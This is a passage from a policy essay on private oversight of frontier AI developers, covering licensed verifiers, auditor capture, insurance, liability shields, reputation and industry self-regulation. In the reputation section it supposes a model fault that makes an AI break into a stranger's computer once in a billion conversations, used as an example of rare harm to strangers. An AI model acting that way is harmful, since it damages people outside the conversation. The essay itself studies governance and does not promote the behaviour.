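| California, SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody, in the original bill | The developer, in the original bill | Originally a defence in court; now unclear |
| Connecticut | Pilot from October 2027 | Nobody | The developer, from up to five | Evidence to use in some private lawsuits |
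| Virginia | Study | Nobody | Not decided | Not decided |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | The largest frontier developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Avoids fines; no protection from lawsuits |

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, it would bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers for the independent verification of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, but not SB 813. A voluntary programme like Connecticut's might survive because it imposes no obligation on developers.

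Read literally, the bill's safety goal could let a very useful model pass even if its developer had skipped cheap precautions. An IVO has to judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $200 billion. It would pass even if the developer had left out a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk and cut the expected loss by $100 billion. The officials who write the detailed rules could require more.

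The developer would also have to say what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, but the bill sets no separate penalty for rejecting them. The IVO would then have to give the developer its opinion of that response, and the developer would have to pass the opinion on to the government.

### When the developer hires its own inspector

Under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the bodies that check them. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an August 2026 essay from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this a key design flaw, because a verifier that rejects developers may lose their business to a more lenient one.

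The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If an accounting firm with 500 clients loses one for being strict, it loses about 0.2% of its income, whereas an IVO with two clients would lose half. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are already small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it. The state required some industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

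About half the plants kept the old system. At the others, the researchers picked auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers unannounced to repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

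Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one. This suggests that the old system had corrupted auditors who could do the job properly. The experiment is much better evidence than the comparisons of certified and uncertified firms, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. But the new system changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

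The FRONTIER Act adopts part of the remedy. The government could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. IVOs would also have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. But developers would still choose their own IVOs. A government could instead assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a levy on the industry, which should be easy to organise because there are only a handful of developers.

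Repeat checks would be less reliable for AI than for smoke. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar results, but two experts could honestly disagree about whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon. An IVO that wanted to please its client could choose the more optimistic view, and a second assessment wouldn't prove it had been dishonest.

Ball relies on a different safeguard, which is that developers would have a reason to avoid a verifier with a bad reputation. If the government revoked a verifier's licence for negligence, every developer that verifier had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. But if one verifier had certified half the industry, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once.

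### How to pay for vigilance

Verifiers need a reason to work hard even when developers don't choose them. Bova and colleagues model this problem as a game. Each private regulator decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting recklessness. Developers see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to be careful. Some are always careful, some always reckless, and some careful only when their regulator is good.

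The developers are racing for a prize. Suppose it is worth $10 billion and two careful developers each have an even chance of winning, so each expects $5 billion. A reckless developer would beat a careful one to the prize, but there is a 20% chance that a disaster wipes out its winnings. Without a good regulator it expects $8 billion, so it is better off being reckless. If a regulator that catches it can make it lose the race, recklessness stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds 37.5%, because 62.5% of $8 billion is $5 billion. (This leaves out the cost of safety work and the value of finishing early, which would both raise the required rate.)

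Good methods cost money, though, and the government may not be able to tell which regulators have invested in them. Suppose these methods cost a regulator $1 million per developer and catch 80% of reckless developers, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches none. The government can pay $2 million per developer in one of three ways. A flat fee goes to every regulator. A *bounty* goes only to a regulator that catches a reckless developer. A *vigilant incentive* goes to every regulator except one that missed a reckless developer. Each cell of the table shows the profit of a regulator that invests, followed by the profit of one that doesn't.

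| How developers behave | Flat fee | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reckless | $1m / $2m | $0.6m / $0 | $0.6m / $0 |
| Careful only under a good regulator | $1m / $2m | −$1m / $0 | $1m / $0 |
| Always careful | $1m / $2m | −$1m / $0 | $1m / $2m |

A flat fee never rewards regulators for investing. A bounty works only as long as developers ignore the regulator, though it looks efficient because the government pays only for results. Once developers learn to behave under a competent regulator, that regulator has nobody to catch and loses money. Regulators then stop investing, and developers become reckless again. The vigilant incentive pays competent regulators for deterring recklessness as well as for detecting it.

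The bottom row shows a remaining weakness. If developers are always careful, a regulator can save money by not checking them. Developers who noticed this could then become reckless, which would make it profitable for the regulator to invest in checking again.

The government must also find out when a regulator has missed something, and the table assumes that it always does. If it learned of only one miss in ten, a regulator that didn't invest would still collect the fee 90% of the time and make $1.8 million on average, compared with $1 million for one that did. The fee would have to exceed $10 million for investing to be more profitable. Everyday faults soon become apparent, but a dangerous tendency that rarely shows itself might go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe. Bova and colleagues therefore treat private regulators as a supplement to the government's own monitoring.

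They also find that under uncertainty, a regulatory market balances reducing risk against slowing down safe companies better than direct government regulation does. This finding comes from a model with 50 companies and 50 regulators, in which the government sets the regulators' pay. The model doesn't include a developer that replaces a strict regulator with a lenient one, so it can't settle the dispute over who should choose the regulator.

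The FRONTIER Act contains something like a vigilant incentive. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give it good reason to put its concerns in writing, even if its client disliked them.

### Insurers instead of verifiers

LawAI would replace this system with compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Suppose a developer wants to drop a safeguard, and doing so would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 1.5%. The developer pays its verifier $5 million a year, and the verifier's business is worth $100 million. Approving the change would raise the verifier's chance of losing that business by 0.5 percentage points, an expected loss of $500,000, but the verifier might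 lose the $5 million fee if it refused. An insurer that had sold the developer a $2 billion policy would expect to pay an extra $10 million a year in claims, so it would refuse the change or raise the premium.

By contrast, the FRONTIER Act makes licensed IVOs almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that had followed the government's rules couldn't be found to have committed such misconduct. This protection has a practical reason, because few firms would agree to inspect a frontier developer if one mistake could leave them owing billions. But an IVO would then have little to lose except its licence.

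Supporters of the bill stress that IVOs would be separate from the companies they assess. An article in Fortune (2026) compares them with the inspectors, auditors and insurers that grew up around earlier technologies, and predicts that the law would create a market for experts who work outside the AI companies. This separation is a good argument against leaving safety testing to the developers, but it doesn't resolve LawAI's objection, because an IVO can be a separate company and still need the developer's business. The bill's drafters seem to recognise this danger, since they would have a government auditor report every year on whether IVOs are independent.

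There are two better arguments for verifiers. An insurer cares about harm only up to the limit of its policy and only if the developer is liable for it, whereas the law can require an IVO to consider a catastrophe of any size. Developers also choose and pay their insurers, as they do their verifiers, so a careless insurer could win customers by charging too little for the risk. Insurance is the stronger check on harm that leads to claims, but a verifier that the government selects seems more promising for harm that no insurer could pay for. A government could require both.

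### When protection from lawsuits makes strangers less safe

A verifier can require only what it can check. If a developer also does useful safety work that a verifier can't easily judge, legal protection may remove the developer's reason to do that work.

Suppose misuse of a model is expected to cause $200 million of harm a year. Filters that block dangerous requests would cost $30 million and prevent $80 million of that harm. The developer could also spend $20 million on engineers who investigate suspicious customers, which would prevent a further $60 million. A verifier can test the filters but can't tell a diligent investigation from a half-hearted one, so the certificate requires only the filters. The table shows how much harm remains if the developer minimizes its own costs.

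| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay for | No certificate | Voluntary certificate that removes all liability | Compulsory certificate, liability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200m | $200m | $120m |
| 20% | $200m | $120m | $120m |
| 50% | $60m | $120m | $60m |

When the developer expects to pay for 10% of the harm, it faces $20 million a year in damages and won't spend $30 million to avoid them. At 20%, it faces $40 million. It wouldn't pay for either precaution just to reduce that amount, but it will install the filters because the certificate then frees it from all $40 million. At 50%, it would have paid for both precautions without the certificate, but with the certificate it can dismiss the engineers, which doubles the harm.

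Legal protection therefore works best when liability is too weak to make a developer careful but strong enough that the developer wants to escape it. Even then, victims lose compensation. In the 20% case, total losses fall from $200 million to $120 million, but the amount victims recover falls from $40 million to nothing.

Liability for misuse is probably fairly weak under current American law. Weil points out in Noema that a developer generally has to pay only if it failed to take a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. The public therefore gives up less by granting protection from lawsuits, but developers also have less reason to seek it. Legal fees could still make the protection worthwhile for them. If the developer in the 10% case also spent $15 million a year on lawyers, it would install the filters to escape $35 million in total costs.

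Courts have hardly begun to decide who pays when AI causes harm. They may come to expect more of developers, but a law that protects certified developers from lawsuits would prevent that. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI argues that liability automatically grows with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who often know best which ones are worth the money. A certificate has neither advantage unless the verifier keeps raising its standard.

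Partial protection might keep both precautions in place. If a certificate cut the developer's share of the harm from 50% to 40%, the engineers would still save it $24 million in damages and cost only $20 million, so the developer would keep them. Its total costs would fall from $80 million to $74 million, so it would want the certificate too. But a developer that expected to pay for 20% of the harm wouldn't join for the same one-fifth reduction, because its costs would rise from $40 million to about $49 million. Connecticut's law, which only lets the developer show its certificate to the court, may well be safe for victims but unattractive to developers. Ball is also open to weakening or removing the protection for the largest disasters.

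A government could also pay certified developers and leave victims' rights unchanged. quevivasbien's *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* finds, in a model of competing AI developers, that subsidies for developers that reach a certified level of safety, or penalties for those that fall short, can be considerably more effective than subsidies for safety spending. In the 20% case, a subsidy of just over $14 million a year would persuade the developer to install the filters while it remained liable for the other $120 million of harm. Taxpayers would bear the cost, so a legislature would find the subsidy harder to approve than a legal protection that costs the state nothing.

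## Reputation, individual and shared

A developer with no certificate and no protection from lawsuits still needs customers, investors and staff, and it may lose them if they come to think its models are dangerous. Their opinion depends partly on the developer's own record and partly on the reputation of the AI industry, which any one developer can damage for all the others.

### What customers can see

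A company's own reputation gives it a reason to take care if customers hear about its failures and can buy from someone else. Askell and colleagues add that, for this incentive to work, the company must expect to keep dealing with the same customers and officials for a long time. Otherwise, losing their trust may cost it less than the safety work would.

Everyday faults in chatbots mostly meet these conditions. Trout points out that anyone can look up how often popular models make up facts, and that reviewers publicise problems with the code these models write. Businesses that build a model into their operations find it harder to foresee what could go wrong, and most users probably don't know how developers collect and use their data.

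Reputation does much less to prevent rare harm to strangers. Suppose customers have a million conversations a day with a model. A fault that produces bad travel advice in one conversation in 10,000 affects 100 customers a day, so the developer soon hears about it. A fault that makes the model break into a stranger's computer once in a billion conversations causes a break-in about every 1,000 days. If the developer replaces the model after six months, there is an 83% chance that the fault never causes a break-in.

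Even if the fault leads to a break-in, the victim may not find out which model was responsible. If investigators trace one break-in in three, and being blamed for one would cost the developer $300 million in lost business, the fault costs the developer only about $18 million on average over the six months, so it wouldn't spend $50 million to find the fault.

Competition can also weaken reputation as an incentive for safety. In the theoretical research that Trout reviews, reputation does less to keep products safe when there are more competitors or their products are more alike. A company also has to survive long enough to benefit from a good name, and studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins. Several leading AI developers are still losing a lot of money.

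Customers might refuse to buy from a company that harms other people, but Microsoft didn't rely on that pressure with facial recognition. According to Askell and colleagues, Microsoft argued in 2018 that people could use the technology to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and asked for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards.

### Safety grades for AI companies

Published ratings could help by showing customers what they can't see for themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes one such rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety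 Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

eWeek warns its readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, because they also cover matters such as governance and transparency. A company that publishes little gives the experts little to praise, so part of each grade is a reward for openness. That is useful to buyers, but a company could earn it without making its models any safer.

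Companies have improved little on existential safety, meaning their preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F in this area. In July 2026 no company did better than a C−, and most still had a D or worse. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But several companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may have prompted these changes more than the grades did.

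The companies' promises to pause are a harder test of whether reputation restrains them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to stop if their models came close to certain danger levels. The reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as eroding a voluntary system that governments haven't yet replaced.

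Anthropic still came first. Customers can prefer the most careful AI company, but that preference gives the leader no reason to stay as careful as before if its competitors are also becoming less careful.

The grades also can't show whether customers reward safety. A better test would be whether business customers move to a company after its grade rises while its prices and model quality stay the same. Comparing sales wouldn't settle the question, because a company with a good grade might also sell a better model.

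Some customers may want a company to relax its rules. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies gradually dropped bans on military uses of their models and began seeking defence partnerships. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers regard this as an emerging source of harm. A company can evidently value a large customer more than the approval of people who dislike what that customer does.

### Staff and investors

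Employees know much more than customers about how carefully a company tests its models, and many of them care. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that staff at technology companies had already shown strong concern about the social effects of their work. In a survey of machine learning experts that Trout cites, 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, however, so the survey doesn't show how many would turn down a well-paid job over safety.

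If skilled people are hard to replace, the threat that they will leave could make a company more careful. But if they do leave, the company loses some of the people most likely to object to its next risky decision. They may also be unable to warn outsiders. The index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from speaking badly of the company, and for suppressing dissent in other ways.

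Investors are more likely to push a start-up towards speed. Trout argues that AI start-ups have promised investors very rapid growth, and that a start-up that stalls may have to close or sell itself to owners who want to grow even faster. An investor with shares in several developers would have more reason to worry about an accident that hurt all of them, but would still ignore most of the harm to strangers.

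### When one accident hurts every company

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public's opinion of the whole American chemical industry was already falling, and the leak lowered it further. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one chemical company and another.

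Whether an accident hurts a company's competitors depends on whom people blame. Suppose one of five AI developers causes an accident that costs it $4 billion of business. If customers blame only that developer, they take their business to the other four. If they lose faith in AI, each of the five might lose $4 billion, for a total of $20 billion.

A precaution that cost $60 million and made the accident 1 percentage point less likely would save the careless developer $40 million in either case, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. But when customers blame everyone, the precaution would save the industry $200 million. The other developers would want it adopted, but each would prefer that someone else pay.

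A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide problems. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge. Trout recounts that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid further bad publicity. The settlement protected the industry's reputation without making any reactor safer.

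Developers could endanger one another even if none of them cared about profit. Suppose five well-meaning developers must each judge whether a dangerous new kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them releases it. With ten developers, the chance is 40%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Concern for reputation doesn't help much, because the developer that makes the mistake believes its model is safe. Comparing test results before release might help more.

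### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators responded to Three Mile Island by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The title refers to the operators' discovery that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

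INPO gives each operator a report card and recommendations, does research and spreads good practice. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but ignoring it can also affect an operator's insurance. Operators must belong to INPO to buy insurance from their mutual, which also uses the inspections to set premiums.

INPO can also share information with the federal regulator. King and Lenox, writing in 2000, knew of two cases in which it had shared its assessment of a plant. The regulator then made its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Trout, citing Rees, adds that INPO once brought about the removal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by giving the regulator damaging information.

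Peer pressure alone could be slow. TMIA, a watchdog group, recounts that an INPO study in December 1985 found continuing decline at PECO, the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The regulator shut down the plant's two reactors 15 months later because of misconduct by operators and managers. INPO's president called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

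Trout notes that the operators didn't create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island, even though the law had made them share the cost of very expensive accidents since 1975. The prospect of paying for a future accident seems to have been too remote to make them act.

### Chemical firms after Bhopal

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. All of its roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce pollution but let them choose by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a firm that persistently broke the rules, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it hadn't expelled any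 firm for breaking the rules by the time of King and Lenox's study.

To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used emissions that 3,606 chemical plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 firms owned the plants, and 130 to 160 of those firms belonged to Responsible Care. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its line of business.

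The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, so they had a lot to lose if the industry's reputation suffered. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies and brands they recognised.) But members also polluted more than similar firms and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. Such firms would benefit most from looking respectable.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind by 0.045 points a year on King and Lenox's scale of relative emissions. Over six years, that would add up to about a third of the usual spread between firms. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, but there was no sign that it reduced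 emissions.

A comparison with the years before Responsible Care gives a similar result. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Estimates for individual plants show a larger increase for members, but still a smaller one than for non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to firms that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

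Later research was even less favourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firms that chose to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out about four years of progress.

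Responsible Care seems to have worked better on accidents than on pollution. Estimates of its effect range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on how researchers correct for the firms' decision to join. Firms may have more reason to use good advice on preventing accidents, because an explosion can injure their own workers, wreck their equipment and make the news, while much of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on other people.

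### What differed

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO's inspectors | Each firm checks itself |
| What happens to a poor performer | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible disclosure to the regulator | Pressure from peers and offers of help |
| Government's role | A regulator can close the plant | No regulator enforces the codes |
| Competition between members | Limited by regulation | Ordinary competition |
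| Number of members | Smaller | About 180 firms |

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from informed outsiders. They also point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct. This is harder for nuclear operators, because advertising could not make up for another accident like Three Mile Island.

King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often rely on outsiders to check compliance and on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. But outside checks alone may not be enough. After Responsible Care later introduced third-party certification, members' emissions didn't start to fall noticeably faster relative to other plants'.

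INPO and Responsible Care differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most. The evidence for INPO is also weaker than its reputation suggests because, as with nuclear insurers, researchers had no similar plants without it for comparison. Without a comparison group, Responsible Care would have looked successful too, because chemical plants cut their toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied.

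### Could AI developers police one another?

Frontier AI developers are few enough to organise, as nuclear operators were, but they compete much harder. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a new model for more testing. The table shows one developer's profit.

| | Its rival waits | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | $10bn | $3bn |
| It rushes | $12bn | $6bn |

Two competing companies would both be better off if they both waited, but each makes more by rushing, whatever the other does. According to Askell and colleagues, cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose a lot if none of them do, gain little by cheating, and lose little if others cheat them. AI developers probably do have a lot to lose if none of them cooperate, but they also have a lot to gain by cheating if being first is valuable.

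A penalty can make up for a lack of trust. A developer that would lose $2.5 billion in fines or business by rushing would wait if it thought its rival was more likely than not to wait too. With a $4 billion penalty, it would wait whatever it expected its rival to do.

This also makes the companies' weakened pause pledges look slightly better. A promise to pause only if competitors do the same could support cooperation, provided each company could check what the others were doing. Without inspections, any company can justify continuing by saying it suspects a competitor of rushing.

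Developers would struggle to impose a penalty themselves, since antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. INPO could turn to a regulator, but an American body for AI would have no regulator with similar powers to turn to unless Congress created one, as the FRONTIER Act would partly do. Trout notes that insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law, so a mutual might have more freedom to enforce standards, although it couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily.

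The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO. Trout thinks it might be the beginning of such a body but says it has a very long way to go. Three of its four founders later weakened their pause pledges. The Forum may never have tried to stop them, but a body able to enforce its members' promises would have had good reason to try.

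Unlike Responsible Care, the Forum doesn't seem to have attracted the worst performers. Its founders include the three companies with the best grades in the 2026 index and none of the three that failed. But the developers most in need of inspection could stay out of a stricter Forum.

Four of the nine developers in the index are Chinese or French, and they would probably suffer too if an American developer caused a disaster. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 strengthened successful campaigns against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland. But a foreign developer might also gain if the US government responded by restricting its American competitors, and an American industry body would have little power over it. INPO's members never had to worry that stricter standards would drive customers to foreign reactors, but businesses can buy access to foreign AI models over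 the internet. Governments would probably need to apply any common standard to foreign models sold in their countries as well as to domestic ones.

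## Whether private incentives displace effort, motives or public rules

A certificate or a cheaper insurance policy rewards only some kinds of safety work, so a developer may do less of the rest. It may also cut its voluntary contributions to safety once a certificate has given it the benefits it wanted. Private rewards could also weaken people's own reasons for being careful, or persuade voters and officials that they don't need a law.

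### Work that nobody tests

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. Paying this way may make the teacher work harder, but also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't cover. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave students answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

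A safety certificate could distort a developer's work in a similar way. Suppose a developer has 20 safety engineers. Some improve a filter that a certifier tests, and the others look for rare failures that no test would find. In a year, *n* engineers prevent $10 million × √*n* of harm if they work on the filter, or $20 million × √*n* if they look for rare failures. The developer itself gains equally from both kinds of work, so it puts ten engineers on each, and they prevent about $95 million of harm a year.

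Now suppose a certificate doubles what the developer gains from the filter. The developer then does best by moving six engineers to the filter, which leaves 16 there and 4 on rare failures. The filter improves, and the certifier can truthfully confirm it, but the 20 engineers now prevent only $80 million of harm. The certificate might bring in enough money to hire more people, but with the same four-to-one split, the developer would need 29 engineers to prevent as much harm as before.

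Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how large the reward for a measured task should be when nobody can measure the other one. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for each unit of the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of filter work and one more unit of research into rare failures. C₁₂ is how fast the cost of another unit of research rises as the developer does more filter work, and C₂₂ is how fast it rises as the developer does more research. The fraction is therefore how much research the developer drops for each unit of filter work it adds.

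If a unit of filter work is worth $10 million and a unit of research $30 million, the reward for each unit of filter work should be $10 million when the developer gives up no research. It falls to $2.5 million if the developer gives up a quarter of a unit of research for each unit of filter work. If the developer gives up half a unit, the formula gives −$5 million, so even a small reward for the filter would do more harm than good. When the measurement is unreliable and the developer dislikes risk, any positive reward should be even smaller.

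The two tasks can also support each other. To pass the certifier's test, a developer might build a system that records everything its agents do. Suppose a study of rare failures would cost $12 million without those records and $7 million with them, and the developer values the results at $8 million. It will do the study only if the certificate has already led it to build the system. The fraction in the formula is then negative, so the reward should be larger than the direct benefit of the tested work. The fraction's sign depends on whether one task makes the other cheaper for the developer, not on how well the two safeguards work together, since safeguards that work very well together could still compete for the same engineers.

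The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from ordinary businesses. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of similar chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory that companies avoid strong rewards when employees also have important work that is hard to measure. Neither pattern shows how much research a safety certificate would displace, and no study seems to have measured this at an AI developer.

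In some cases the theory recommends no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed fee is best if a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work would be worthless. This assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of careful work without a bonus. An AI developer has a third task, making its models more capable, which customers reward heavily. If the certificate disappeared, the engineers might move to new products instead of research into rare failures.

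Separating the jobs may work better. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the other tasks to someone else. In the example, the developer could guarantee ten engineers for rare failures and use the certificate's income to hire six more for the filter. Together the two teams would prevent about $103 million of harm, more than before the certificate existed. But the guarantee has to be credible, because the developer would still gain by moving engineers from rare failures to the filter. An insurer or a public institute could employ the engineers working on rare failures itself, so that the developer couldn't reassign them.

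### When a penalty becomes a price

The social scientist Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying people for blood could reduce the supply, because donors would come to see their gift as a sale. This is *motivational crowding out*, in which a payment or penalty weakens someone's own reasons for doing the right thing. Unlike the multitask problem, it can happen even when a person has only one task and everyone can see how well they do it.

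The best-known experiment on the subject took place at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents collected their children late. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late parents for four weeks, had some of the centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (a few dollars) for twelve weeks, and then removed it. There were about eight late arrivals a week before the fine, and the number roughly doubled after it was introduced, according to Zviran's *Monetary Fine Encourage Parents to Pick Their Child Late from Daycare*. The number didn't fall when the fine ended.

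Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them pay for the extra time. But Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that penalties change what people know. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. The fine showed them that the consequences were mild. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents didn't forget what they had learned.

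The result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, cites the study in complaining that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results too uncritically. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) explains that the original study had only weekly averages for each centre, which can't show whether many punctual parents started coming late or a few unpunctual ones came late more often. The experiment also tested only one small fine. A fine of 1,000 shekels would presumably have made most parents arrive on time, even if it reduced their guilt.

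### Companies and their safety staff

The explanation based on information applies to companies more easily than the findings about guilt do, because a company doesn't feel guilty. Suppose a developer keeps a safeguard that costs $20 million a year because it fears that regulators would shut it down after an accident. If the government then announces that the penalty for dropping the safeguard is $5 million, the developer may drop it and pay. A certificate could have the same effect by showing exactly how little a developer has to do to satisfy its customers. Large companies have lawyers, though, so they probably learn less from a penalty than the parents did from the fine.

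A company's employees have consciences, and its safety staff may have the most motivation to lose. Many of them probably chose the work because they worry about what AI might do, and they may raise problems nobody pays them to look for.

Suppose 20 engineers each report two worrying faults a year because they think it's right, and ten others report none. The company introduces a bonus for each report, and the ten start reporting three faults each. If the other 20 come to see reporting as a paid task and each report one fault fewer, the total still rises from 40 to 50. If only five engineers had been reporting none, the total would fall from 40 to 35. A bonus is therefore riskier in a team whose members already report a lot of faults without one.

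Insurance discounts and certificates, however, go to the company, and an engineer may never see any of the money. These incentives are therefore less likely than personal bonuses to change how engineers feel about their work. They could even help conscientious staff argue for delaying a release, because managers who weren't moved by the danger to strangers may be persuaded if the company would lose its insurance by going ahead. But if researchers have to spend their time filling in forms to keep the certificate, some may lose interest or leave. These are guesses about how staff would react, since the experiments involved parents and students. AI companies could test them by comparing what safety teams report before and after a certificate takes effect.

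### Voluntary action and support for laws

Private oversight could also make governments less able or less willing to act. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, gave this warning in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, a 2025 Dispatch article about the original version of California's SB 813, which offered certified developers protection from lawsuits.

Leicht points out that developers will pay for such protection only if they fear lawsuits even when they have been careful. Supporters of the scheme therefore have a reason to leave liability law unpredictable, because clearer rules would make certificates less attractive. Governments that rely on private bodies would also have less reason to hire experts and keep up with the technology. They could find it harder to regulate AI later, which would seem to confirm that private oversight was necessary.

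Another part of the argument is that lawsuits come too late. Leicht compares private verifiers with the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis, and doubts that the threat of damages would restrain people who expect their models to transform the world. A developer that thinks a new model will earn it $1 trillion won't delay the release for long to avoid a 10% chance of a $10 billion lawsuit, and only a government can order the developer to stop.

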